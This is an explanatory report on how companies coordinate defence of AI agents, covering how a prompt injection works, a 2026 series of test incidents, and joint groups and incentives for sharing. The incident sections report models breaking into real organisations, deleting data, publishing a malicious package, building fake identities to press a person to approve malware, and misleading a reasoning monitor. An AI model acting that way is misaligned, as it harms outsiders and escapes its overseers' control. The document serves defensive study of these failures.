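# Industry coordination on AI agent security: how companies organise shared defence

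## Why the security of AI agents is shared work

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by using tools, such as a browser, a code runner or a company database. A chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, but an agent can also open the invoice, compare it with the order, write to the supplier and book the payment. Agent security is the work of keeping such systems from doing harm, whether or not an attacker is involved. Much of this work is ordinary engineering inside one company. But an agent's parts usually come from several companies, and some failures arise from how those parts interact. No single company can see the whole of such a failure or repair it alone. Security researchers and vendors set up joint groups mainly to deal with these failures.

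### The parts of an agent and who supplies them

An AI agent is built around a model, which a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains. By itself, a model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles what the model receives, keeps a memory of earlier steps and carries out the tool calls that the model writes. Model developers sell harnesses, software firms build others, and some companies write their own. The tools, such as mail, calendars, document stores and payment services, come mostly from outside firms. The company that deploys the agent gives it an identity (the accounts it acts under) and a set of permissions, which individual users often extend by clicking "allow". Whoever runs each part usually keeps the logs and alarms for that part, so there are several partial records of what the agent did and often no complete one.

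An agent's harness communicates with tools through a protocol, an agreed format for requests and replies. One widely used protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published as an open standard in 2024. A tool maker writes one MCP connector, and any agent that supports MCP can then call the tool. Users can permit a tool for a single task or grant one-time access to sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, cautions in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the security of these permissions depends on how carefully each company implements them as well as on the protocol.

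A permission is an example of a control, which is a measure that prevents, limits or detects harm. Some controls are fixed rules. For example, an agent without a network connection cannot send a file out, whatever the model writes. Others, such as a classifier that flags suspicious text, work only some of the time. The companies along the chain do not all have access to the same kind of control.

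### One poisoned document

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise the week's documents from suppliers. One of them, a price list from an unknown sender, contains a paragraph in white type on a white page, with instructions to find the staff salary file, mail it to an outside address and leave this out of the summary. The harness uses a document tool to fetch the full text of the price list, including the white paragraph, and passes it to the model with the worker's request. The model then writes two tool calls, one to fetch the salary file and one to mail it. The harness carries out both because the worker's account has permission to do so. The worker gets an accurate summary of the documents and doesn't notice that the salary file was sent.

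This attack is called prompt injection. An attacker places text in material an agent reads, and the text makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Such attacks exploit an old weakness. Computer security has long depended on keeping the code a machine runs separate from the data it works on, and many classic attacks disguise code as data. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written for Perplexity, a company that sells agents, calls agents perhaps the most severe instance of the problem so far. A language model receives both the worker's request and the white paragraph as plain text, and it cannot reliably tell which of them has authority.

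Four kinds of company could help to prevent a repetition, and each knows something different about the event.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text going into and out of the model, if its contracts allow it to keep and read that text. It has no way to know whether the outside address was legitimate. | It can train the model to rank instructions by their source, and run classifiers that flag injections. Both lower the odds of success without removing the weakness. |
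| Tool makers | One valid request to read a document and, perhaps at a different firm, one valid request to send a mail. | They can strip invisible text, label outside material and offer narrower permissions. |
| Protocol maintainers | Nothing until someone reports it, since no traffic passes through them. | They can revise the standard, for example how a tool asks for permission. Others must then adopt the revision. |
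| Deploying company | Its own logs, the recipient and the file that left. | It can cut the agent's access, limit outgoing mail to approved addresses or require a person's approval, for its own agents only. |

A real objection to sharing the work is that the company deploying an agent has the strongest remedy, so each company could be left to restrict its own agents. Practitioners speak of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The attack on the office worker needs all three, so a company can defeat it by removing any one.

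Companies depend on each other for security partly because an office agent is much less useful if it cannot read documents from strangers or send mail. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that deployers have to trade usability against security here. Many will presumably keep these abilities and rely on partial controls that other companies operate. A fix at one firm also does not protect the others. If a firm finds in its logs that a price list carried an attack, the same list may have gone to a thousand firms that use the same document tool, and the rest will not know about it.

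### Attacks on agents, agents that overstep, and AI as a weapon

Outsiders attack AI agents through methods such as prompt injection, planting false entries in an agent's memory, and corrupting a tool it relies on. Agents also exceed their authority with no attacker involved, typically by pursuing a legitimate task in ways nobody approved. And people use AI, including agents, to attack others. This report covers the first two problems, and discusses the third only where the same groups work on it.

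A company that finds an intruder working at machine speed cannot easily tell from its logs whether a criminal sent the agent or whether it escaped from a developer's experiment. This is another reason why the owner of the damaged system and the developer of the model need a way to talk to each other.

Agents can also overstep because of a failure between companies. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during security exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. An outside partner had built the exercises. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, they did. The day before that disclosure, Irregular, a startup that tests models for several developers, had notified OpenAI of a similar event, in which a misconfigured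 environment was connected to the internet and the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems in tests that Irregular ran. Irregular said that such risks require "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem", as quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

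The earliest known case in this series dates from January 2026, and Anthropic found it only after publishing the others. If someone had noticed it at the time and told the other developers, the later break-ins might not have happened. This is a guess, because the public accounts link Meta's case to the fault Anthropic had disclosed but are less specific about Google's.

Opinions differ on what failed. Experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments that people had built. Anthropic at first took much the same view, but partly withdrew it after closer study. It concluded that its models had read the evidence selectively, in favour of carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents. The two diagnoses are compatible, so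 the testing company has to close the connection and the model's developer has to change the model.

### Where ordinary software practice stops working

Software companies have a standard routine for handling security flaws. Someone finds a flaw, the maker writes a patch, and the flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so customers can check whether they are running the faulty version. This routine depends on the flaw being in a definite place and behaving the same way each time.

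An agent's behaviour varies from run to run. In one of the 2026 incidents, an Anthropic research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same record, it kept attacking in most of the repeats, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models behaved harmfully in roughly 30 per cent. This is a considerable improvement, but a company could not tell its customers that the problem was fixed.

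Detection has a similar problem. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated misled the monitor too.

*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who supports the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed scheme for confidential reports of AI failures. Krell said that when a model uses access it should never have reached, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish".

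This goes too far as a description of agents in general. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects models to local files and messaging services, has had flaws with ordinary CVE numbers. Li and colleagues point out that one of them let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click, and the model's behaviour played no part in it. Companies can mostly handle flaws in harnesses, connectors and tools through the established process for software vulnerabilities. For flaws in behaviour, they need to share something else, perhaps a description of the pattern, a test that measures how often it occurs, or a permission setting that limits the damage.

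### What went wrong in 2026

An incident is an event that affects someone because a system was broken into or an agent did something unauthorised. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or caused no harm. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a near miss that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

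The best public chronology is the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). It covers July to late October, starting with OpenAI's announcement that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The table lists most of the other events in the chronology, with some detail from Anthropic's later assessment.

| Made public | Event | Effect on outsiders |
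|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic models in three security tests (a fourth came to light later) | Break-ins at real organisations. One model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records; another published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed |
| 5 August | A Meta model in a security test | Break-in at one company |
| 18 September | Google's Gemini in security tests in May | Break-ins at three companies, through a guessed password or exposed credentials |
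| 24 September | An OpenAI agent on an Australian health statistics portal, 18 June | Unauthorised entry; no access to personal information |
| 25 September | OpenAI agents on US government websites | They read public information; OpenAI found no compromise |
| 28 September | Unattributed agents at Library and Archives Canada, May and June | Hacking attempts that apparently failed |
| 9 October | An Anthropic model on a Philadelphia police website, 18 July | A false tip about a homicide, which ended up as spam |
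| 23 October | An Anthropic model in a UK government test | Fake identities, used to press a real person to approve malware |

Almost all of these incidents began in developers' own testing or training, often with the usual safeguards reduced, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Tests can still cause real harm, such as the loss of a company's records. Some of the incidents were also slow to become public. The Australian entry became public after more than three months, and Google disclosed the May break-ins only after a newspaper asked.

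No event in the timeline involves an outsider hijacking a customer's agent, the kind of attack described in the price list story. This doesn't mean such attacks are rare, because the timeline largely reflects what developers and outside researchers found when they looked for stray activity by developers' agents. A company that finds a poisoned document in its own mail has much less reason to disclose it publicly.

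Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure mixes internal tests with real-world activity, and successful attempts with failed ones. Most of these cases are not known to have caused real-world harm, so they would not count as incidents in the sense given above. The number of runs explains much of the total. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs, a rate that would produce 15,000 attempts in a million runs. But Anthropic had designed those experiments so that the task was impossible without escaping, so the rate in everyday work should be far lower.

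The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint puts the number OpenAI had made public at 27, and adds that the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

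Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million records of model activity and found no case as severe as the four it already knew of, which comprised seven runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 "actions" by two models. Runs, actions, incidents and losses of control cannot be added together, and nobody outside the companies can say which developer has the worse record. On the public evidence, at most dozens of events had a demonstrable effect on an outsider. There was far more lesser misbehaviour, but only the developers can examine it.

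### Defence-oriented work

Those records are useful to defenders, but parts of them would also be useful to attackers. Work is defence-oriented when its output helps those protecting systems more than those attacking them. A rule that detects a known pattern of misuse qualifies, as does a safe default configuration for a tool, but a public step-by-step account of an unrepaired flaw does not.

Much security work can help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic notified the parties affected by the Mythos 5 incident, then published the full record so that others could build on its analysis. Developers train their classifiers on collections of known prompt injections, but the same collections would save an attacker some weeks of effort. Whether compiling such a collection is defence-oriented depends on who receives it and whether the products vulnerable to those injections have changed by then.

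## Choosing the group's form, members and rules

A collection of known attacks helps defenders only if it reaches the right people, so a joint group's usefulness depends heavily on whom its founders allow to join. The founders must also decide how long the group will last, who pays, who votes and who may use what it produces. Most of these choices are hard to undo. Companies that joined a group with public meetings are unlikely to share secrets with it a year later, and a group of six rivals will struggle to present its advice as the view of the whole industry.

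### The choices a founder faces

A task force is a group of people from several organisations set up to do a defined piece of joint work. Some task forces finish and disband, and others become standing bodies. A temporary group is cheap and has a deadline, but nobody remains to correct its report. That is a drawback in AI agent security, where advice goes out of date quickly. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), one of the larger standing groups, published guidance on the Model Context Protocol in January 2026 and had announced a second version by that summer (CoSAI, 2026). However, a standing group needs staff and a budget, and it may look for new work once it finishes the old work.

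Admission can be open or by invitation. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, lets anyone contribute. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that develop the most capable models. Akrites, an effort to repair widely used open-source software, falls between the two. Its host, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that houses many open-source projects, invites organisations that contribute engineers or money.

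An open group gets more reviewers and probably wider adoption, but it is poorly suited to keeping secrets. If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 per cent in a group of six and about 63 per cent in a group of a hundred. The 1 per cent is invented and real leaks are not independent, but the effect of size is large enough that groups whose members all know each other and groups that publish everything tend to do different work.

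Founders also choose between a group made up only of companies and a wider one. Independent researchers find many of the flaws and have no product to protect. Governments can act on recommendations that companies cannot carry out, though some companies will speak less freely in front of a possible regulator. Founders can easily overlook customers. The Blueprint Alliance, which the identity-management company Okta leads, has a household appliance maker and a disaster-relief charity as advisers, presumably because they have to use whatever the vendors design.

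A group can give all its members equal votes or give more influence to those that pay more. CoSAI gives each sponsor one vote, whatever it pays. In its policy programme, the AI Alliance, an open-source group that IBM and Meta started in 2023, offers platinum members a seat on the steering committee and gold members a vote for the committee. Selling seats probably raises more money from large firms, but it also makes the group easy to criticise when its advice happens to suit its biggest payer.

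The Linux Foundation often uses a directed fund, which pools members' dues for one stated purpose. Its *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* for a cryptography group requires companies to join the foundation before they can join the group. The group's governing board can amend its charter only with the foundation's approval, which protects small members from a board that large ones dominate.

Open-source groups usually have contributors sign an agreement that lets everyone use their work under an open licence, so ownership of the results looks like the simplest choice. Legal ownership may matter less, though, than who writes the first working version. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP, runs on a directed fund, but AI CERTs, a certification company, relays a TechCrunch warning that early reference code could still set the defaults everyone ends up using.

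### Two earlier groups and what came of them

The Ransomware Task Force began as a temporary group. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, convened it at the end of 2020, when criminals were locking the files of hospitals and schools and demanding payment. More than 60 people took part, from security firms, software companies, insurers, police forces and governments. In late April 2021 they published a report with 48 recommendations, many of them for governments. Eight days later a ransomware attack led to the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast, and officials who needed a plan could use the report.

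The US government later took measures that closely match some of the task force's recommendations. The White House convened an international initiative against ransomware that October, and in 2022 Congress passed a law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report ransom payments. By 2023 the institute counted some action on 92 per cent of the recommendations and significant progress on half.

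However, the institute was assessing its own project, and acting on a recommendation does not necessarily reduce ransomware. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid more than $1 billion in 2023, a record at the time, and about a third less in 2024. Nobody knows what criminals would have collected without the task force. I think crediting the report alone would be too generous, because the pipeline attack did so much to create demand for it.

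The precedent is only partly encouraging for AI agents. A short-lived group can achieve a lot when someone else has the power to act on its report and a crisis gives them a reason to. Governments had much of that power over ransomware, but companies would have to make most of the fixes to agents, and many of them would be writing the recommendations for themselves.

The second precedent, the Core Infrastructure Initiative, began as a fund set up after researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in April 2014. The flaw was in OpenSSL, free software that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and it let outsiders read scraps of a server's memory, including passwords and keys. After the disclosure, the public learned that OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within three weeks the Linux Foundation had persuaded 13 companies, including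 Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, to pay at least $100,000 a year each for three years, which came to $3.9 million.

The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and supported a few other neglected projects. It worked well at OpenSSL, where the problem was a shortage of money. But such a fund reaches only the projects that someone has thought to list. In August 2020 the Linux Foundation merged the initiative with a parallel effort from the code-hosting company GitHub to form the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Sixteen months later a severe flaw became public in Log4j, a volunteer-maintained logging tool that many companies were running without knowing it.

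OpenSSF separates money from engineering. Its *Organizational Structure Overview* assigns the budget and legal matters to a governing board, which may meet in private, and oversight of projects to a technical council, which generally meets in public. The foundation is still raising money on a scale that the 2014 fund never reached. In March 2026 OpenSSF (2026) reported a $12.5 million grant from leading AI providers to itself and a sister project, Alpha-Omega. The grant is partly meant to help overworked maintainers deal with a growing number of AI-generated security reports, according to the Linux Foundation, and the donors' own products helped to create that burden.

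CoSAI has used SLSA, an OpenSSF framework for recording how a piece of software was built, as a starting point for its work on AI models. Such reuse is probably the best argument for a standing body, since a temporary group would have had nobody to maintain the framework until the AI industry needed it.

### Seven groups in 2026

The table compares the main groups that work on agent security or the standards it relies on. Membership figures are the latest from the groups, their members or the trade press, and they do not all measure the same thing.

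| Group | Founder and date | Host | Members | Purpose | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | Google and partners, July 2024 | OASIS Open, a standards body | More than 50 sponsors, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI | Shared practices for building and running AI securely | Public guidance papers |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA, July 2026 | Linux Foundation since September 2026 | More than 100 companies, without Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI | Open tools for defending AI systems and agents | Software, and a proposed exchange for incident reports |
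| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, July 2023 | Its own non-profit | A few leading developers; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | Safety and security of the most capable models | Reports on good practice, and an agreement to share information |
| OWASP agent security project | Volunteers in OWASP's generative AI project | OWASP Foundation | Anyone who contributes | Explaining the main risks of agents to developers | A top-ten list of risks |
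| Agentic AI Foundation | Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, December 2025 | Linux Foundation | More than 200 organisations | A neutral home for agent standards and software | Maintenance of MCP and other projects |
| Blueprint Alliance | Okta, September 2026 | No separate host; Okta leads it | 12 founding companies and two advisers | Common ways to identify and govern agents | A reference architecture |
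| AIUC-1 Consortium | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up | AIUC | Security executives and researchers; more than 40 executives contributed to a 2026 briefing | A standard against which auditors can test agents | The AIUC-1 standard |

Founders tend to define the problem in terms of what they sell. Okta sells identity-management software, and the Blueprint Alliance starts from the principle that every agent needs its own identity. SC Media found it unclear how a data-security company, for example, would put the alliance's six principles into practice. According to Okta's *Industry Leaders Form the Blueprint Alliance* (2026), the architecture grew out of a blueprint introduced that March, so the design existed before the other members joined. Google owns two of the 12 founding members, Wiz and Google Cloud, so the founders are not all independent of one another.

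AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it has reason to want a standard that is demanding but that many customers can pass. Its consortium has drawn on both buyers and sellers of AI, including security chiefs from Deutsche Börse and Confluent. Evidence that the standard prevents incidents will take longer to gather. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory that contributed to the consortium's briefing, acknowledged in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* that nobody has yet compared incident rates at scale. Koyejo also co-founded Virtue AI, which published a case study of a financial firm that had applied controls of this kind.

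When a group's founder has a commercial interest in its standard, a company considering membership should ask which problems the founder has no reason to raise. The standard can still be right, and Okta's engineers probably know more about identity than most people.

### CoSAI and the rules of a standards body

Google spent about a year assembling CoSAI and introduced it with its partners at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the founders, so the group included direct competitors from the start. Meta joined later as a premier sponsor, the highest tier.

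The founders placed the coalition at OASIS Open, an international consortium known for standards such as the OpenDocument file format, instead of creating a new non-profit. OASIS already had a rulebook, contributor agreements and a process for turning a document into a formal standard and submitting it to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). An existing rulebook also suits a group of rivals because none of them wrote it.

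The project governing board leads CoSAI and has one voting representative from each sponsor and one from the technical steering committee. It sets the strategy, controls the budget and approves official publications. The steering committee advises the board and oversees the technical work, and CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* provides for appointed seats for academic, non-profit and government bodies. Staff from Google and Cisco chair the board, and staff from IBM and Anthropic chair the committee.

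Dues depend mainly on size. CoSAI's *Join Us* lists annual dues of $70,000 for premier sponsors, between $2,600 and $31,500 for other companies, and $1,300 for academic and some public bodies. Each organisation has one vote, so a start-up with nine employees that pays $2,600 has the same vote as Google, which pays $70,000. A large company can still have more influence, because it can assign several engineers to write the drafts that everybody else votes on. Fifty sponsors at the top rate would bring in only $3.5 million a year, and most sponsors presumably pay less, so the coalition depends heavily on members' staff time.

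Four workstreams do the technical work:

- **Software supply chain.** Contributors extend existing methods for tracing software to AI models, so that a buyer can check who trained a model and whether anyone has tampered with it since.
- **Preparing defenders.** This workstream studies how AI changes both attack and defence, and where security teams should invest in response.
- **Risk governance.** Its contributors write a common list of risks and controls, with checklists and a scorecard that companies can use to assess themselves.
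- **Secure design for agents.** Contributors work out patterns for building agents safely, including how an agent should hold credentials. The coalition started with three workstreams in 2024 and added this one later.

Anyone who signs the contributor agreement can propose text or code, even if they are not a sponsor. The steering committee can also appoint outsiders as maintainers, who decide which changes go in. An employee who contributes on behalf of a company also needs the company's signature, so that the company cannot claim the work back later.

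OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) require the board of a group like CoSAI to give contributors at least 14 days' notice and then hold a ballot before approving a specification. Electronic ballots stay open for at least seven days, so the formal steps alone can take three weeks. That is fine for a design guide but far too slow for responding to an attack in progress. The board can clarify or narrow the binding scope in its charter but can never widen it, so founders have to write the scope broadly from the start.

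Most important, official discussions and documents must stay on publicly visible tools that OASIS has authorised. Maintainers may mark a contribution as out of date but may not delete it. These rules make it hard for one sponsor to steer the work unnoticed. They also make CoSAI's official channels unsuitable for discussing an unrepaired flaw in a member's agent. Its founders chose a form that suits public guidance, so a group that wants to exchange confidential information would need a different one.

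### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train and run AI models, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 inaugural partners, including NVIDIA, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Hugging Face and the open-source assistant OpenClaw.

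The partners proposed building an open "defence stack" of free software and models to protect each layer of an agent, from its identity and permissions to the isolated environment it runs in. A week later, participants published the proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange. This was fast for a coalition of this size, though several members had brought projects they were already running.

Critics complained that the new alliance had aims and a long list of partners but no charter. Without one, outsiders could not tell who would decide what counted as the alliance's work or whether NVIDIA could overrule the others. Alan Shimel, head of the publisher Techstrong, wrote that the effort needed "one neutral home". Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, was also troubled that a single company largely directed an industry consortium, and asked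 why NVIDIA had not chosen a neutral host from the start.

NVIDIA gave up that position after about five weeks. On 2 September the Linux Foundation announced that it had taken over governance of the alliance, under a charter that reportedly took effect the day before. The foundation had been a partner from the start and had offered itself at the launch as neutral ground for competitors, and Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes the move as formalising a role it had already begun to play.

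Companies can now contribute code without appearing to work for NVIDIA, and NVIDIA cannot shut down the alliance if its priorities change. The mix of companies doing the work may change more slowly. The alliance's most prominent new product, Model Risk Bench, is a set of tools for assessing risks in AI models. NVIDIA developed it with Microsoft and other alliance partners, and it came out at NVIDIA's own conference on 1 December.

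The Open Secure AI Alliance's membership has grown quickly. In October its website listed more than 100 companies, according to Tech.eu. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites industry, researchers and government partners to join. Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, said in October that the Linux Foundation was vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" of applicants. He explained the vetting by saying there are some companies, countries and organisations "that you may not want to be part of this", but gave no further criteria. Some vetting makes sense if members are going to exchange incident reports, but an alliance that argues for transparency would do well to publish its criteria.

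Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were still missing from the alliance's list in October. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, from 2 December, names none of them among the partners that contributed to Model Risk Bench. The alliance includes other model developers, such as Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and SpaceX's AI division. But these four are among the leading AI developers, and each holds records of its models' behaviour that outsiders cannot examine. When the alliance launched, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, said that the major developers "need to be at the table" (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*).

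Their reasons are only partly known. According to The Stack's *Anthropic insists it's not pushing open weight AI ban, but*, Anthropic stayed out because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is plausible, but in its published statement at the time, Anthropic argued against an industry letter on open models and didn't mention the alliance.

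The same explanation does not fit Meta, Google or OpenAI. Meta signed that letter, Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend, and all three have released open-weight models. When asked about OpenAI, Weatherford mentioned the queue of applicants but did not say that OpenAI was in it. All four companies sponsor CoSAI and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they have not turned against cooperation in general.

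### NVIDIA's interest in open models

The letter is central to the suspicion that the alliance serves its founder, NVIDIA. Microsoft organised the letter, which appeared on 24 July, while US officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signers and reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban. NVIDIA launched the alliance three days after the letter appeared. The alliance called for regulators to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

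NVIDIA has commercial reasons to want this. Companies that run open models on their own machines need chips, and thousands of such buyers would make NVIDIA less dependent on a few giant customers, some of which design their own chips. NVIDIA also develops open models and is expected to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main site for distributing them and a founding partner of the alliance. Weatherford was fairly open about the political aim, saying NVIDIA wanted "to get ahead of the conversation" about new laws.

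Some of the alliance's early advocacy had little to do with security. In its statement on joining, the Linux Foundation asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation, training one model on another's output, with misappropriation. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The dispute is about commercial advantage and national policy, and a company that joined to improve its agents' permissions might not expect to be on one side of it.

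The strongest argument for open models comes from an incident at Hugging Face. When its staff tried to analyse the attack by OpenAI's models, safety filters on closed American models hindered them, so they turned to a Chinese open-weight model. The Linux Foundation concludes that defenders could respond only because they had access to open models. It argues more broadly that outsiders can inspect and repair open systems, and that a few closed systems create single points of failure. NVIDIA says defenders need both open and closed models.

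The incident shows that a security team may need a capable model that will not refuse to look at malicious code. The developer of a closed model could also meet that need by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, although the defenders would have to arrange this before the attack and trust the developer with their data. One successful defence cannot settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Amodei replies that nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are public, that guardrails on such models are hard to enforce, and that testing before release should decide the matter.

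The move to the Linux Foundation deals with part of the objection, because the foundation is neutral between NVIDIA and its competitors. But it signed the letter and exists to promote open source, so it isn't neutral between open and closed models. This need not affect the quality of the alliance's software, which companies can inspect and test for themselves. However, the alliance is unlikely ever to conclude that a particular open model was too dangerous to release, so anyone who wants a judgement on that question will need another source.

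### Are there too many alliances?

In August, Willing (2026) warned in *AI Cybersecurity Needs Collective Defense, But Multiplying Alliances Risk Confusing Enterprise Buyers* that companies could end up with more partners, dashboards and contractual obligations without being any less exposed to attack. The Blueprint Alliance appeared the following month. The Linux Foundation alone now hosts the Open Secure AI Alliance, the Agentic AI Foundation, OpenSSF, Akrites and the Appia Foundation, which writes criteria for checking whether AI systems meet international standards.

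Several companies belong to more than one group. CrowdStrike, Databricks, Salesforce and ServiceNow are founding members of the Blueprint Alliance, and all four had joined NVIDIA's alliance two months earlier. NVIDIA, Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Dell support both NVIDIA's alliance and CoSAI. Shared membership can help groups coordinate, but it also draws on a limited supply of people who understand agents well enough to write useful guidance.

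Whether the groups duplicate one another depends on the task. CoSAI and the Agentic AI Foundation both deal with MCP, but CoSAI's contributors can only advise on how to use it safely, while the foundation looks after the protocol itself, so each would be less useful without the other. The confidential exchanges differ in membership. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement among leading developers, while the exchange that NVIDIA's alliance has proposed would serve a much wider range of companies. Companies may need to pass a report about an agent from one exchange to the other, because a model's developer and the companies that deploy it often belong to different groups.

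The complaint is strongest for published guidance. CoSAI issued a paper on agents' identities and access rights in April 2026, and the Blueprint Alliance announced an architecture for much the same problem in September. CoSAI, OWASP and the partnership of NVIDIA and Microsoft also have separate lists of risks, and AIUC-1 has its own requirements. A company that has to answer to customers using different lists will spend time translating between them without making anyone safer.

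Some groups are trying to limit the overlap. OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance for cloud computing, have taken seats on CoSAI's technical steering committee to coordinate their plans. The Blueprint Alliance's members have promised to build on existing protocols, including MCP, which should at least keep their products compatible with other companies' work.

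Brian Gracely of Red Hat, which belongs to NVIDIA's alliance, told Willing that competition leads to better outcomes and that the market would consolidate in time. Open-source security did consolidate, but the merger that created OpenSSF came six years after the Core Infrastructure Initiative began. Until AI agent security groups consolidate too, a company that can spare one expert will probably do best to join the group that can change something the company depends on, and to read the other groups' papers for free.

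## What keeps companies from sharing: law, liability and incentives

Joining a security group does not commit a company to sharing information with it. Suppose a firm discovers that a poisoned price list in its mail let an outsider get its salary file. A warning would help every other firm that uses the same document tool. But to write one, the firm has to spend staff time, admit the breach and perhaps hand evidence to a future plaintiff. The firm gains nothing from the warning because it already knows about the attack.

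### The arithmetic of a ten-firm group

Suppose that whenever one firm in a group of ten files a report, it loses 5 units and each of the other nine gains 1. Each report then gives the group a net gain of 4. If every firm files one report, each gains 9 units, loses 5 and ends up 4 ahead. A firm that stays silent while the others report keeps all 9. Whatever the others do, a firm is 5 units better off staying silent, so if each firm decides alone, none will report.

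Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn of the University of Maryland reached the same result with a more general model in 2003. In their model, firms choose how much to spend on security, and sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security for less money. All firms can be better off, but each is tempted to break the agreement and rely on what the others spend, so they benefit only if something rewards sharing or penalises firms that don't share. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose added price competition in 2005 and found sharing more valuable where customers can easily switch between products. That is mildly encouraging for AI developers, though this finding also comes from a theoretical model.

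A group can make reporting a condition of membership, but it cannot easily detect unreported incidents. If a hidden incident has a one-in-four chance of coming to light, the penalty must exceed 20 units to outweigh the cost of reporting. Outside researchers have recently made discovery more likely. The broadcaster CNA noted in November 2026 that AI firms had disclosed some break-ins by their agents only after independent researchers discovered them.

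Firms can also return each other's reports with reports of their own if they expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose each firm has one incident a year, and the group collapses for good as soon as anyone stays silent. An honest firm gains 4 units a year for as long as the group lasts, and one that stays silent gains 9 once. If p is the chance that the group survives from one year to the next, an honest firm gains 4/(1 − p) units in total on average, which is more than 9 when p is above about 56 per cent. This case favours sharing, because it assumes that the others notice the silence and that all firms have equally much to report. A large developer with hundreds of incidents would give far more than it got.

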